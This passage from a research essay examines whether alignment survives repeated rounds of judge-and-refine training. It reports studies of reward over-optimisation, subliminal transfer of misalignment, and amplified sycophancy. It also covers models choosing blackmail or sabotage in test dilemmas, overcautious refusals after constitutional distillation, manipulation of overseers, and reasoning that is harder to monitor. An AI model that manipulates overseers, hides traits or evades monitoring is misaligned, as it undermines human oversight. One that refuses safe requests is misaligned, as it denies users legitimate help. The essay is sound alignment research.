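With a reward model that copies the judge's scores and a KL weight β of 0.5, full optimisation multiplies the weight of each flawed email by e^(3/0.5) = e⁶, or about 403. The new share is

(0.01 × 403) / (0.01 × 403 + 0.99) ≈ 80%

In one round, then, imitation roughly doubles the flaw, while reward maximisation makes it the normal result.

Repeating the process removes most of this difference. If each new model writes the next pair of emails, the share of flawed emails after n rounds is 1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ).

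| Rounds of best-of-two | Flawed emails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% |
| 7 | 72.4% |
| 8 | 92.4% |

Seven rounds have the same effect as a single round of picking the best of 128 emails from the original model. Repeatedly imitating selected answers therefore also optimises the judge's score, even though no step looks like reinforcement learning.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) gives a general proof of this effect. When developers repeatedly retrain a model on samples that someone has selected, the model's average reward rises towards the maximum and the variation in reward disappears. The proof uses a standard model of choice in which better samples are more likely, but not certain, to be picked.

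A higher KL weight can make reward maximisation as mild as best-of-two. In the example, the flawed share would rise to about 17% with a weight of 1, but only to 1.99% with a weight of 4.3, the same as after one round of best-of-two. Developers can also stop training early, as Ye and Benton did before over-optimisation set in. Wei Dai suggested quantilisation, which means picking at random from a top fraction of answers instead of taking the best. A random pick from the top 10% would be flawed 10% of the time, because all the flawed emails are in that group. However much the judge overrates a flaw, sampling from the top 10% can't make it more than ten times as common in one round.

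The size of the judge's error matters much more under reward maximisation than under imitation, because imitation depends only on which email the judge prefers, while reward maximisation also depends on how strongly the judge prefers it. Suppose one email in a million contains a strange phrase that the judge overrates by 10 points. One round of best-of-two raises the share of such emails to two in a million, and developers who collect 10,000 pairs would probably never see one. Full optimisation with a KL weight of 0.5 multiplies their odds by e²⁰ and raises their share to 99.8%, though a real training run might not find the phrase at all.

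DPO has a related weakness. If the judge always prefers flawed emails, the loss keeps falling as the gap in probability grows, so β alone doesn't set a stopping point. With self-distillation, if reading the critique raises the flawed share from 1% to 5%, a policy that perfectly matched a fixed teacher would also stop at 5%, because training doesn't reward it for scoring higher than the teacher. The danger is that the critique changes the teacher in ways the developers didn't want.

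### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested which kind of feedback makes a good teacher. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 282 maths problems that it could sometimes solve, and tested it on 30 others. They compared three kinds of training:

- An outcome reward, which checks only whether the final answer is right. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.
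- Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen a reference solution.
- Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen a critique of the model's own attempt, step by step. A much larger model with 32 billion parameters wrote these critiques.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority vote of 12 correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
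| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

On average accuracy, the critiques beat the outcome reward by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27.

A critique can be more useful than a full solution because of its effect on the training signal for each token, which is the teacher's log probability for the token minus the policy's. When the teacher had seen a reference solution, this signal was slightly negative almost everywhere, even in entirely correct attempts, because the reference used different wording and notation. This pushed the policy to change its style as well as correct its mistakes. When the teacher had seen a step-by-step critique instead, the signal was positive for the correct steps and strongly negative around the error.

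This worked only if the critic copied the right parts of the attempt. When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the wrong step. When the critic called a step correct without quoting it, the teacher favoured other wording and the signal for that step turned negative. The best critiques repeated the attempt up to the error, replaced the wrong step and continued from there. An ordinary critic's comment, like the one about the tenant's apologies, has none of this structure.

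Self-distillation's 16-point lead over the outcome reward is probably an overestimate. Kara and Ersoy tested each method at several points in training and reported its best score on the same 30 problems. By the end of training, the lead was about 8 points. The teacher also had its step-by-step thinking mode on while the policy had it off, so some of the gain may not come from feedback. Kara and Ersoy used forward KL, so the experiment doesn't test the reverse KL version given above.

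The critic had also seen the correct solution. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a critique matters, but it doesn't show that a model can teach itself this way without a stronger helper or an answer key.

### Distilling a written constitution

Self-distillation could in principle replace much of Constitutional AI. Instead of asking for critiques and revisions, developers could show the teacher a list of safety principles and train the policy to match the teacher without seeing the list. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with reverse KL on Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text.

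AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. On one benchmark, the trained model's win rate was 64.52% for safety but only 25% for helpfulness. When asked about training elephants for a circus, the original model described the common methods and warned that they are widely considered abusive. The trained model began by declining to help and gave a shorter answer.

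The policy's answers had few words in common with the principles, so it hadn't simply learned to recite them. The problem began with the teacher, which was the same model after reading the principles. It wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers, and reverse KL then pushed the policy further in that direction. Wen and colleagues tried to keep more variety by adding a forward KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain. Helpfulness recovered to 45.86%, but the safety win rate fell to 50.76%, which erased almost all of the safety gain.

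They explain the loss with a simple geometric model. A list of principles mostly covers what to avoid, not what makes an answer good. If safer answers also tend to be less expressive, training the model away from unsafe answers makes all its answers less expressive, even though nobody asked for that.

They fixed this by training the teacher first. With the principles in its context, they fine-tuned it on two kinds of data. One was the original model's own answers, which preserved its normal style. The other was safe answers from more capable models, which the original model rewrote and the researchers matched to its usual length. They then distilled this teacher into the policy.

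| Training of Qwen3-VL 4B | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Safe requests answered, on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.00% | 50.00% | 94.98% |
| Self-distillation from principles | 64.52% | 25.00% | 96.59% |
| Reward maximisation | 63.84% | 50.70% | 51.79% |
| Repaired distillation | 77.76% | 81.29% | 94.80% |

The reward in the third row combined safety and helpfulness. Training with it avoided the fall in helpfulness on the first benchmark, but the model refused almost half of the safe requests on the other. Each method had a serious side effect that a single safety score would not have shown.

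The repair clearly works better on these benchmarks, although some of the improvement comes from the more capable models that supplied the safe answers. With a different 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning without the principles already reached 74.53% for safety and 83.94% for helpfulness. The repair also depended on how long the teacher was trained. Training it for five passes through the data instead of two reduced the policy's safety win rate from 77.76% to 55.69%.

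The failed version is the more informative result for premise 2. The teacher was the same model with a list of reasonable principles, about as well-intentioned an expert as a developer could choose, yet distillation still lost part of what the developers cared about.

### When correct answers make a model worse

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in mathematics. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard problems. Without help, it solved 30% of them and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including about 180 words of doubt such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When it could see a full solution, it solved 98% and wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer, including about nine such words.

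The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. In one version it had written them without help, and in the other it had seen the solutions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79% | 92.19% |
| 800 correct answers written without help | 51.04% | 90.93% |
| 800 correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.21% | 65.52% |

A judge that checked correctness would have approved every answer in both sets. In one set, the model wrote with a solution in view, which made its answers short and confident. A model trained to imitate those answers writes just as confidently when it has no solution to work from, and is less likely to stop and look for mistakes.

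On-policy self-distillation had the same problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher could see the full solution, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only a short version of the solution without the reasoning. It was larger when the teacher was slowly updated to match the policy, because the teacher then became more confident as the policy did.

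Kim and colleagues also penalised the ten most typical words of doubt during ordinary GRPO training, with no solution in view. Accuracy fell again, though by less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models learned from their own reasoning with the expressions of doubt suppressed. One model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, while three other models' scores fell by only two to four problems out of 30. These tests are fairly strong evidence that losing the expressions of doubt causes part of the harm.

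Self-distillation works well in some fields. Earlier researchers used it to make chemistry answers both more accurate and shorter. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry data contained only six main types of question, and that the test used similar ones. Confidence does little harm when new problems resemble the training problems. This may also explain why Kara and Ersoy's model improved even with reference solutions, since they trained it on 282 problems and tested it on others from the same collection.

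A judge-and-refine loop creates this risk whenever the critic or reviser has information that the trained model won't have. Suppose the critic is given the tenant's lease, and the revised email correctly cites a clause about heating repairs. If the lease is missing from the training prompt, the policy learns to cite clauses in leases it hasn't seen. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping in the prompt whatever the revision relied on, or by training on revisions that ask for missing information.

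### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, a careful reader could have noticed what was wrong with the training data, because the answers were shorter, more cautious or more confident. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

Researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

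Misalignment spread in the same way. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The teacher solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including some that recommended murder, about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

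The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or very similar ones. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start with the same parameters and the teacher changes its own by a small amount Δ. If the student takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some data, using squared error, its step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where J describes how those outputs respond to the parameters. The inner product of this step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the data is about.

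Later research found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary for transfer, but that transfer is usually far weaker without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control model in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

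*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that produce a trait. Vectors taken from one version of a model helped predict number lists written by another version from the same family, but not lists written by models from other families.

Researchers have some disagreement about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a small model when they trained all the parameters.

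Judge-and-refine loops usually meet the condition of a shared base model, since the reviser is often the model being trained. If the reviser and that model are identical, the reviser has no hidden trait that the model lacks. The risk comes from whatever makes them different, such as an instruction, a set of principles or extra training. In Constitutional AI, the assistant that wrote the revisions complied with harmful requests. If it shared a pretrained model with the one that Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions, some of its willingness to comply could have passed to the new model through text that looked harmless. The finished model was more harmless overall, so any such effect was smaller than the benefit of the revisions.

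Self-distillation still has this problem, even though the policy writes its own text. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy training with reverse KL passed on animal preferences more consistently, and with less training, than training on number lists. They had screened the policy's text for references to the preferred animal, but the teacher's probabilities still contained information about it. Removing animal names from those probabilities greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

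A judge may pass on a trait to the student without writing anything the student reads. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested this with a judge that chose between two of the student's own answers. A judge that had only been told to have a preference had no clear effect when it gave its choices as text. Fine-tuning the preference into the judge produced a more consistent effect, although the results are preliminary.

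*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can also pass traits to a student through its scores. The researchers trained pairs of students with GRPO, using judges that had been given different favourite animals, and gave the lowest reward to any answer that named one. They then compared the two students in each pair to separate the effect of the judge's preference from the other effects of training. If the finding extends to more serious traits, reading the selected answers would not be enough to check a loop, because the trait would be in the pattern of the judge's choices.

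## Does alignment survive repeated rounds?

Christiano's induction works only if its three premises hold in every round. The evidence below is indirect, because none of the experiments runs a judge-and-refine loop for many rounds and checks each time whether the model still tries to do what people want. Implanted habits usually persist or fade when each new model imitates the last, but they tend to grow when developers keep applying DPO to the same weights. Agents that learn from their own experience often get worse again after a round or two. Alignment training carries over to new situations only some of the time, which matters because each round is supposed to produce a model that can take on new work.

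### How small errors add up

An argument by induction that alignment survives repeated rounds fails if each round only nearly preserves it. Suppose each round has an independent 1% chance of losing alignment, and that no later round restores it. The chance that alignment survives n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. For a 95% chance of surviving 100 rounds, developers would have to reduce the risk per round to about 0.05%. The 1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the risk for a real loop.

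The answer depends heavily on the assumption that rounds fail independently. If the 1% instead reflects doubt about whether the method works at all, and a method that works once works every time, then the chance of success stays at 99% however many rounds there are. Recovery would also help. If each round had a 1% chance of losing alignment and a 10% chance of restoring it once lost, the chance of being aligned would settle at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. But recovery from a complete loss is hard to count on, because a misaligned model would help set the standard for its successor.

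Developers could take smaller steps so that each overseer has a bigger lead over the model it trains, but this requires more rounds. Going from 10 rounds to 20 lowers total risk only if the risk per round falls by more than half.

Alignment could also wear away gradually. Let d[t] be the distance between the model's behaviour and what people want after t rounds, and suppose that

d[t+1] = k d[t] + e

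where e is the new error that each round adds and k is the fraction of the old error that the next model inherits. The table shows the total error when the first model has none and each round adds 1 unit.

| k | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

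If k is below 1, each round corrects part of the old error and the total settles at e ÷ (1 − k). If k is 1, the total grows by e each round. If k is above 1, the total grows faster each round, at least until the behaviour can't get any more extreme. Christiano's hope that a corrigible model will correct its own small errors is in effect a hope that k is below 1.

This equation is also an illustration, since a real loop would have a different k for each kind of fault. A critic that reliably detects missing dates might keep k close to zero for that fault in emails to the landlord, while a judge that rewards flattery pushes k above 1 for flattery.

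### Training models on their own outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when each model learns from the one before. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They implanted one of seven traits in a model: misalignment, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism they called "lucky", a mystical and gushing tone they called "bliss", and pessimism about NVIDIA shares.

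The researchers implanted a trait by training the initial model on a small set of examples showing it. This seed model wrote new text, the next model learned from that text, and so on for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100 for both trait strength and coherence. The researchers counted a trait as strengthened if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onwards. They chose 15 points so that ordinary variation between runs would rarely count.

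They compared three kinds of training, and tested DPO in two versions. They did not test every trait in every setting.

| Training | Where each new model starts | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | Initial model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Initial model | Strengthened in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO, restarted | Initial model | Mostly did not strengthen |
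| DPO, continued | Previous model | Strengthened reliably |

With chat answers, traits rarely strengthened, and when they did, the result depended on small details. The lucky trait grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and had each model write 30 or 40 answers for the next. With 26 seed examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When they repeated four of the successful runs with new random choices but the same seed model, the increase returned in 5 of 10 attempts for sycophancy and in none of 10 for lucky. When they also retrained the seed model, the increase never returned. Larger datasets made traits last longer but did not make them grow, and with enough seed examples the bliss trait persisted for 20 cycles.

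In the document setting, models wrote free-form text instead of answering questions, which roughly imitates how AI-written text enters the training data of later models. The researchers tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, both bliss and misalignment could grow when each model wrote 30 documents for the next, but persisted or faded with 50. Some of these increases survived changes to the training settings, so they were less fragile than the increases seen with chat answers.

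When a trait did grow under fine-tuning, the text usually deteriorated. The luckiest model ended up writing almost nothing but good-luck emojis, and the misaligned one wrote short, repetitive insults. Developers would notice a model like that, but they might not notice a mild trait that persists without growing, which is the more common result.

### Continuing from the last model or starting again

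In the main DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as better and the initial model's as worse. In one variant, the worse answer came from the model one cycle before the latest. Sometimes they continued training the latest model, as a company might when it regularly updates a product based on user feedback. The traits then grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most lucky runs, but sentences became very short by the fourth cycle in the examples the researchers examined closely. The researchers consider this the most worrying setting because a model can become much more biased and still seem to work.

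When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but the trait stopped increasing after the second cycle.

The anchor in DPO helps explain the difference. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, and in these experiments the reference was the model that started the cycle. Under continued training, the reference moves too, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in one cycle but not how far it moves in total. If training fully optimises the same reward r in every round, then after n continued rounds

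π[n](y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(n r(x, y)/β) / Z[n](x)

where Z[n](x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This equals a single round with a penalty only one nth as large. In the earlier selection example, a KL weight of 4.3 raised the share of flawed emails from 1% to 2%. Ten continued rounds with that weight would raise it to about 92%, while ten restarted rounds would each end at 2%, as long as the judge's scores stayed the same. The experiments had no fixed reward like this, so the calculation shows only how a moving reference can let small changes build up.

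Both versions fit Christiano's equation, which specifies what the new model learns from but not which weights it starts with. Restarting could therefore be an easy safeguard, but the new model has to relearn everything useful from earlier rounds, and it can do so only if the training data still contain it.

Roe and colleagues also suggest mixing fine-tuning on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset into a DPO loop, but have not tested this. The dataset would work as an anchor only if it stayed independent of the loop. If each model chose or rewrote the dataset for its successor, the model's preferences could re-enter training through the data.

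These results are useful evidence about inherited traits but a weak test of a judge-and-refine loop, because nothing in the tested loop assesses quality. The fine-tuned models learn from their predecessor's answers without a critic commenting on them or a judge choosing the best, and in DPO the latest answer is automatically treated as the preferred one. GPT-4o-mini only measures the results. A judge could weaken a trait by rejecting answers that show it. Under plain imitation, it could also strengthen one. In the selection example, eight rounds of choosing between two emails made a rare flaw almost universal. Restarting wouldn't prevent that, because the new model would learn the flaw from the chosen emails.

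The experiments were also small, using little data, single-turn prompts and models from only two families, many with a few billion parameters and the largest with 70 billion. The researchers implanted each trait on purpose, often in an extreme form, and a subtle tendency that develops during ordinary training may behave differently. Roe and colleagues cite some less reassuring earlier results. In a 2025 experiment by Wang and co-authors, political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on its own documents. Ren and co-authors proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, iterated training strengthens biases a model already has.

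### When the teacher gets worse

Christiano's induction also requires each model to be good enough at helping to train the next. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this can fail within three rounds. They studied agents that learn from their own experience. An agent attempts household tasks in a text-based simulation, or crafting tasks in a game, and writes a summary of what happened. A copy of the agent that can see the summary then teaches a student to act the same way without it. The student becomes both the next agent and the next teacher.

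The researchers tested two existing methods of this kind, OEL and SDPO, with two Qwen models on three sets of tasks. OEL scored lower after the third round than after the first in all six combinations of model and task set. SDPO did so in five of the six, though in one case by only half a point. The largest fall was for OEL with the 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar household tasks. It succeeded on 57.0% of them before training, 66.7% after one round and 41.4% after three.

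The teachers also got worse. When the researchers gave successive models the same tasks with the same summaries, success declined over the rounds under both methods. Training had taught each model to act without a summary, but the training objective did not require it to stay good at using one, which it needed to do as the next teacher.

ReSAIL adds a penalty for changing how the student behaves when it does see a summary. It also concentrates training on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most, and keeps attempts with many such steps from dominating the training. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks, which was 39.6% before training.

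| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| OEL with selected steps | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| OEL with the penalty | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| OEL with full ReSAIL | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selecting steps gave the best result after one round and the worst after three, so a developer who tested only one round would have chosen the wrong method. With full ReSAIL, average success never fell from one round to the next in any combination. Training required about 23% more resources than with OEL in the one case the researchers measured.

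In these experiments, Jin, Xu and colleagues tested the agents' abilities but not their aims. They also ran only three rounds, and their error bars cover variation in the finished agents' wording but not variation between training runs. Still, the mechanism could apply to oversight. A model might keep giving good answers while becoming a worse critic or judge, unless developers also train and test it in that role. A similar penalty might preserve the model's ability to judge, but it would also preserve any flaws in its judgement.

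Gains can also shrink without reversing. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be less harmful, using no human preference labels. The model answered each question twice, once after instructions to be ethical and once after instructions that allowed anything. It then scored each answer by how much more probable the answer was under the ethical instructions than under the permissive ones, and the researchers trained it on the pairs with DPO.

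GPT-4 compared each new model with the one before. On one set of safety prompts, the first trained model won 55% of comparisons and lost 8%, a lead of 47 points. The second model led the first by 10 points, and the third led the second by 3. On another set, the leads were 39, 6 and 3 points. By the third round, most comparisons were ties.

This could mean that the model had learned most of what it could from the method. The result doesn't show that alignment was preserved, because GPT-4 compared only neighbouring models on familiar kinds of prompt. The scoring method also agreed with people on 79% of pairs the model had written itself but only 51% of pairs from other sources, which is little better than chance. It may therefore be unreliable for judging a capable successor, whose answers might look very different from the model's own.

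### Is "preserving alignment" well defined?

The experiments above track a trait or a success rate. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that alignment depends on what a system does and how much power it has, so it isn't a property of this kind. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send, but the same filter might not be aligned if it controlled the email system.

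Let T[n] be the tasks that model A[n] works on and P[n] the actions it can take. Armstrong accepted that developers could probably find a process that keeps the next model, A[n+1], aligned on the same tasks and actions. But the scheme needs A[n+1] to be aligned on harder tasks, T[n+1], with more possible actions, P[n+1]. Good behaviour in the old setting doesn't establish this. A model that writes honest emails for a tenant may have no chance to do serious harm, while its successor might manage the tenant's money and negotiate with the landlord.

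Armstrong also worried about selection. Suppose a human asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the human likes. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce plans the human accepts, and after a few rounds they may have become very good at manipulating the human. A test for alignment can have the same effect, because it rewards whatever passes. Judge-and-refine loops add this selection pressure deliberately. Armstrong compared the process to a random walk, in which imperfect local checks guide every step but nobody has defined the end point.

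One commenter replied that Christiano's scheme aims to preserve corrigibility, a goal that could stay the same as the tasks change. They added that H would also have to be corrigible, and that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values. Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because corrigibility doesn't resolve contradictions between the things people want. Another commenter agreed that the scheme doesn't guarantee alignment, but thought that dividing work into small tasks would let people inspect it and find where problems started.

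Christiano defines alignment to include overseeing the next model well, which answers the logical part of the objection by making the induction valid. Armstrong thought any such property would probably fail to carry over to the next model, be too narrow, or already contain everything people want, which would make the induction unnecessary. A reader answered that early models don't need a complete set of values. A model that is uncertain about what people want, and therefore keeps checking with them, might stay safe through many rounds while it learns.

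Another reader suggested a fault that a check on each step could miss. A system's aims might give no weight to energy use, and the system might use ten times more energy after each round. If it started at one watt, it would use ten gigawatts after ten rounds. Its aims would be the same throughout, so a check for changes in aims would find none.

Armstrong also objected that the scheme leaves hard problems unsolved, such as how to stop models from manipulating H. Christiano had replied generally to this kind of criticism in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, saying that many of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised also affect the alternatives. That is a reasonable defence of working on the scheme, but it doesn't support the inductive step.

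### Does alignment training carry over to new tasks?

Developers can test part of Armstrong's objection by training a model to behave well on one kind of task and then seeing how it behaves on another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

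Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas, after an AI judge had checked that the assistant behaved well in each one. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then gave the assistant instructions about ethics while it wrote its responses, and removed the instructions before training. The responses now explained the ethical reasons for the decision, and the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

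Training on cases so close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in broader automated audits. The researchers note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. This dataset was one twenty-eighth of the size but reduced misbehaviour by about as much, and the resulting model did better in the broader audit.

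Claude made the advice data by writing a response, reviewing the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and rewriting the response to fit the constitution better. These steps closely resemble the critique and revision in a judge-and-refine loop. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. This result is some of the best evidence that distilling revised answers can improve behaviour on tasks unlike those in the training data.

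Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems also helped, together reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement from training on documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. But the researchers created the data in a single pass, rather than having each improved model write the training data for the next. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and that these methods wouldn't prevent cheating if other parts of training rewarded it.

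Other results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about AI behaviour before the final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI made little difference. By contrast, Anthropic reports that AI agents doing alignment research found a way to reduce deception that also worked in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times as large.

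Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was more pessimistic than the account Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had given seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues searched through many datasets to find ones that generalised well, and their first attempt didn't. In a loop that runs automatically, developers would need to know that each round's data will generalise well.

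### Good averages and rare situations

Developers can check a new model by measuring its average behaviour on prompts like those it trained on, but a high average can hide a serious fault that appears only in rare situations. Suppose one request in 1,000 gives a model the chance to help a tenant by inventing an earlier complaint to the landlord, and the model lies every time. It is still honest 99.9% of the time. If its successor inherits the habit and handles legal disputes, where one request in five offers such a chance, the successor will lie in 20% of its replies.

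Testing on more prompts helps only up to a point. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, a random sample of 300 prompts contains no failures 74% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 contains none 5% of the time. Even a perfect score on 3,000 prompts therefore leaves a rate of about one in 1,000 plausible, which could mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The calculation also applies only if the new model's work resembles the sample, so it gives no limit on the failure rate for tasks that don't appear there.

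Most tests described as new are only slightly new, according to *Broadening the training set for alignment*. For a network trained to recognise forks, a similar fork in familiar lighting is technically new, but it is a much easier test than a wooden fork with two prongs seen from below through a glass table. Training a chatbot and then relying on it to run large parts of society would be a large change, like the one to the wooden fork.

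Good behaviour in training can also have more than one cause. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could still generalise to different values, so an overseer who looked only at the fine-tuning examples could not tell which values they had learned. Subliminal learning creates a similar problem, since a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't appear to contain it.

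In the inductive argument, overseeing the next model is one of these unusual situations. A model may answer millions of ordinary requests before it has to judge a successor more capable than itself, and its record on those requests is weak evidence of how well it will judge. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He described most current language models as fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

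Checking each step may also get harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A critic or judge that reads only text would then have less information about how each new model reached its answer. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity, which could give an overseer evidence about situations that the test prompts don't cover.
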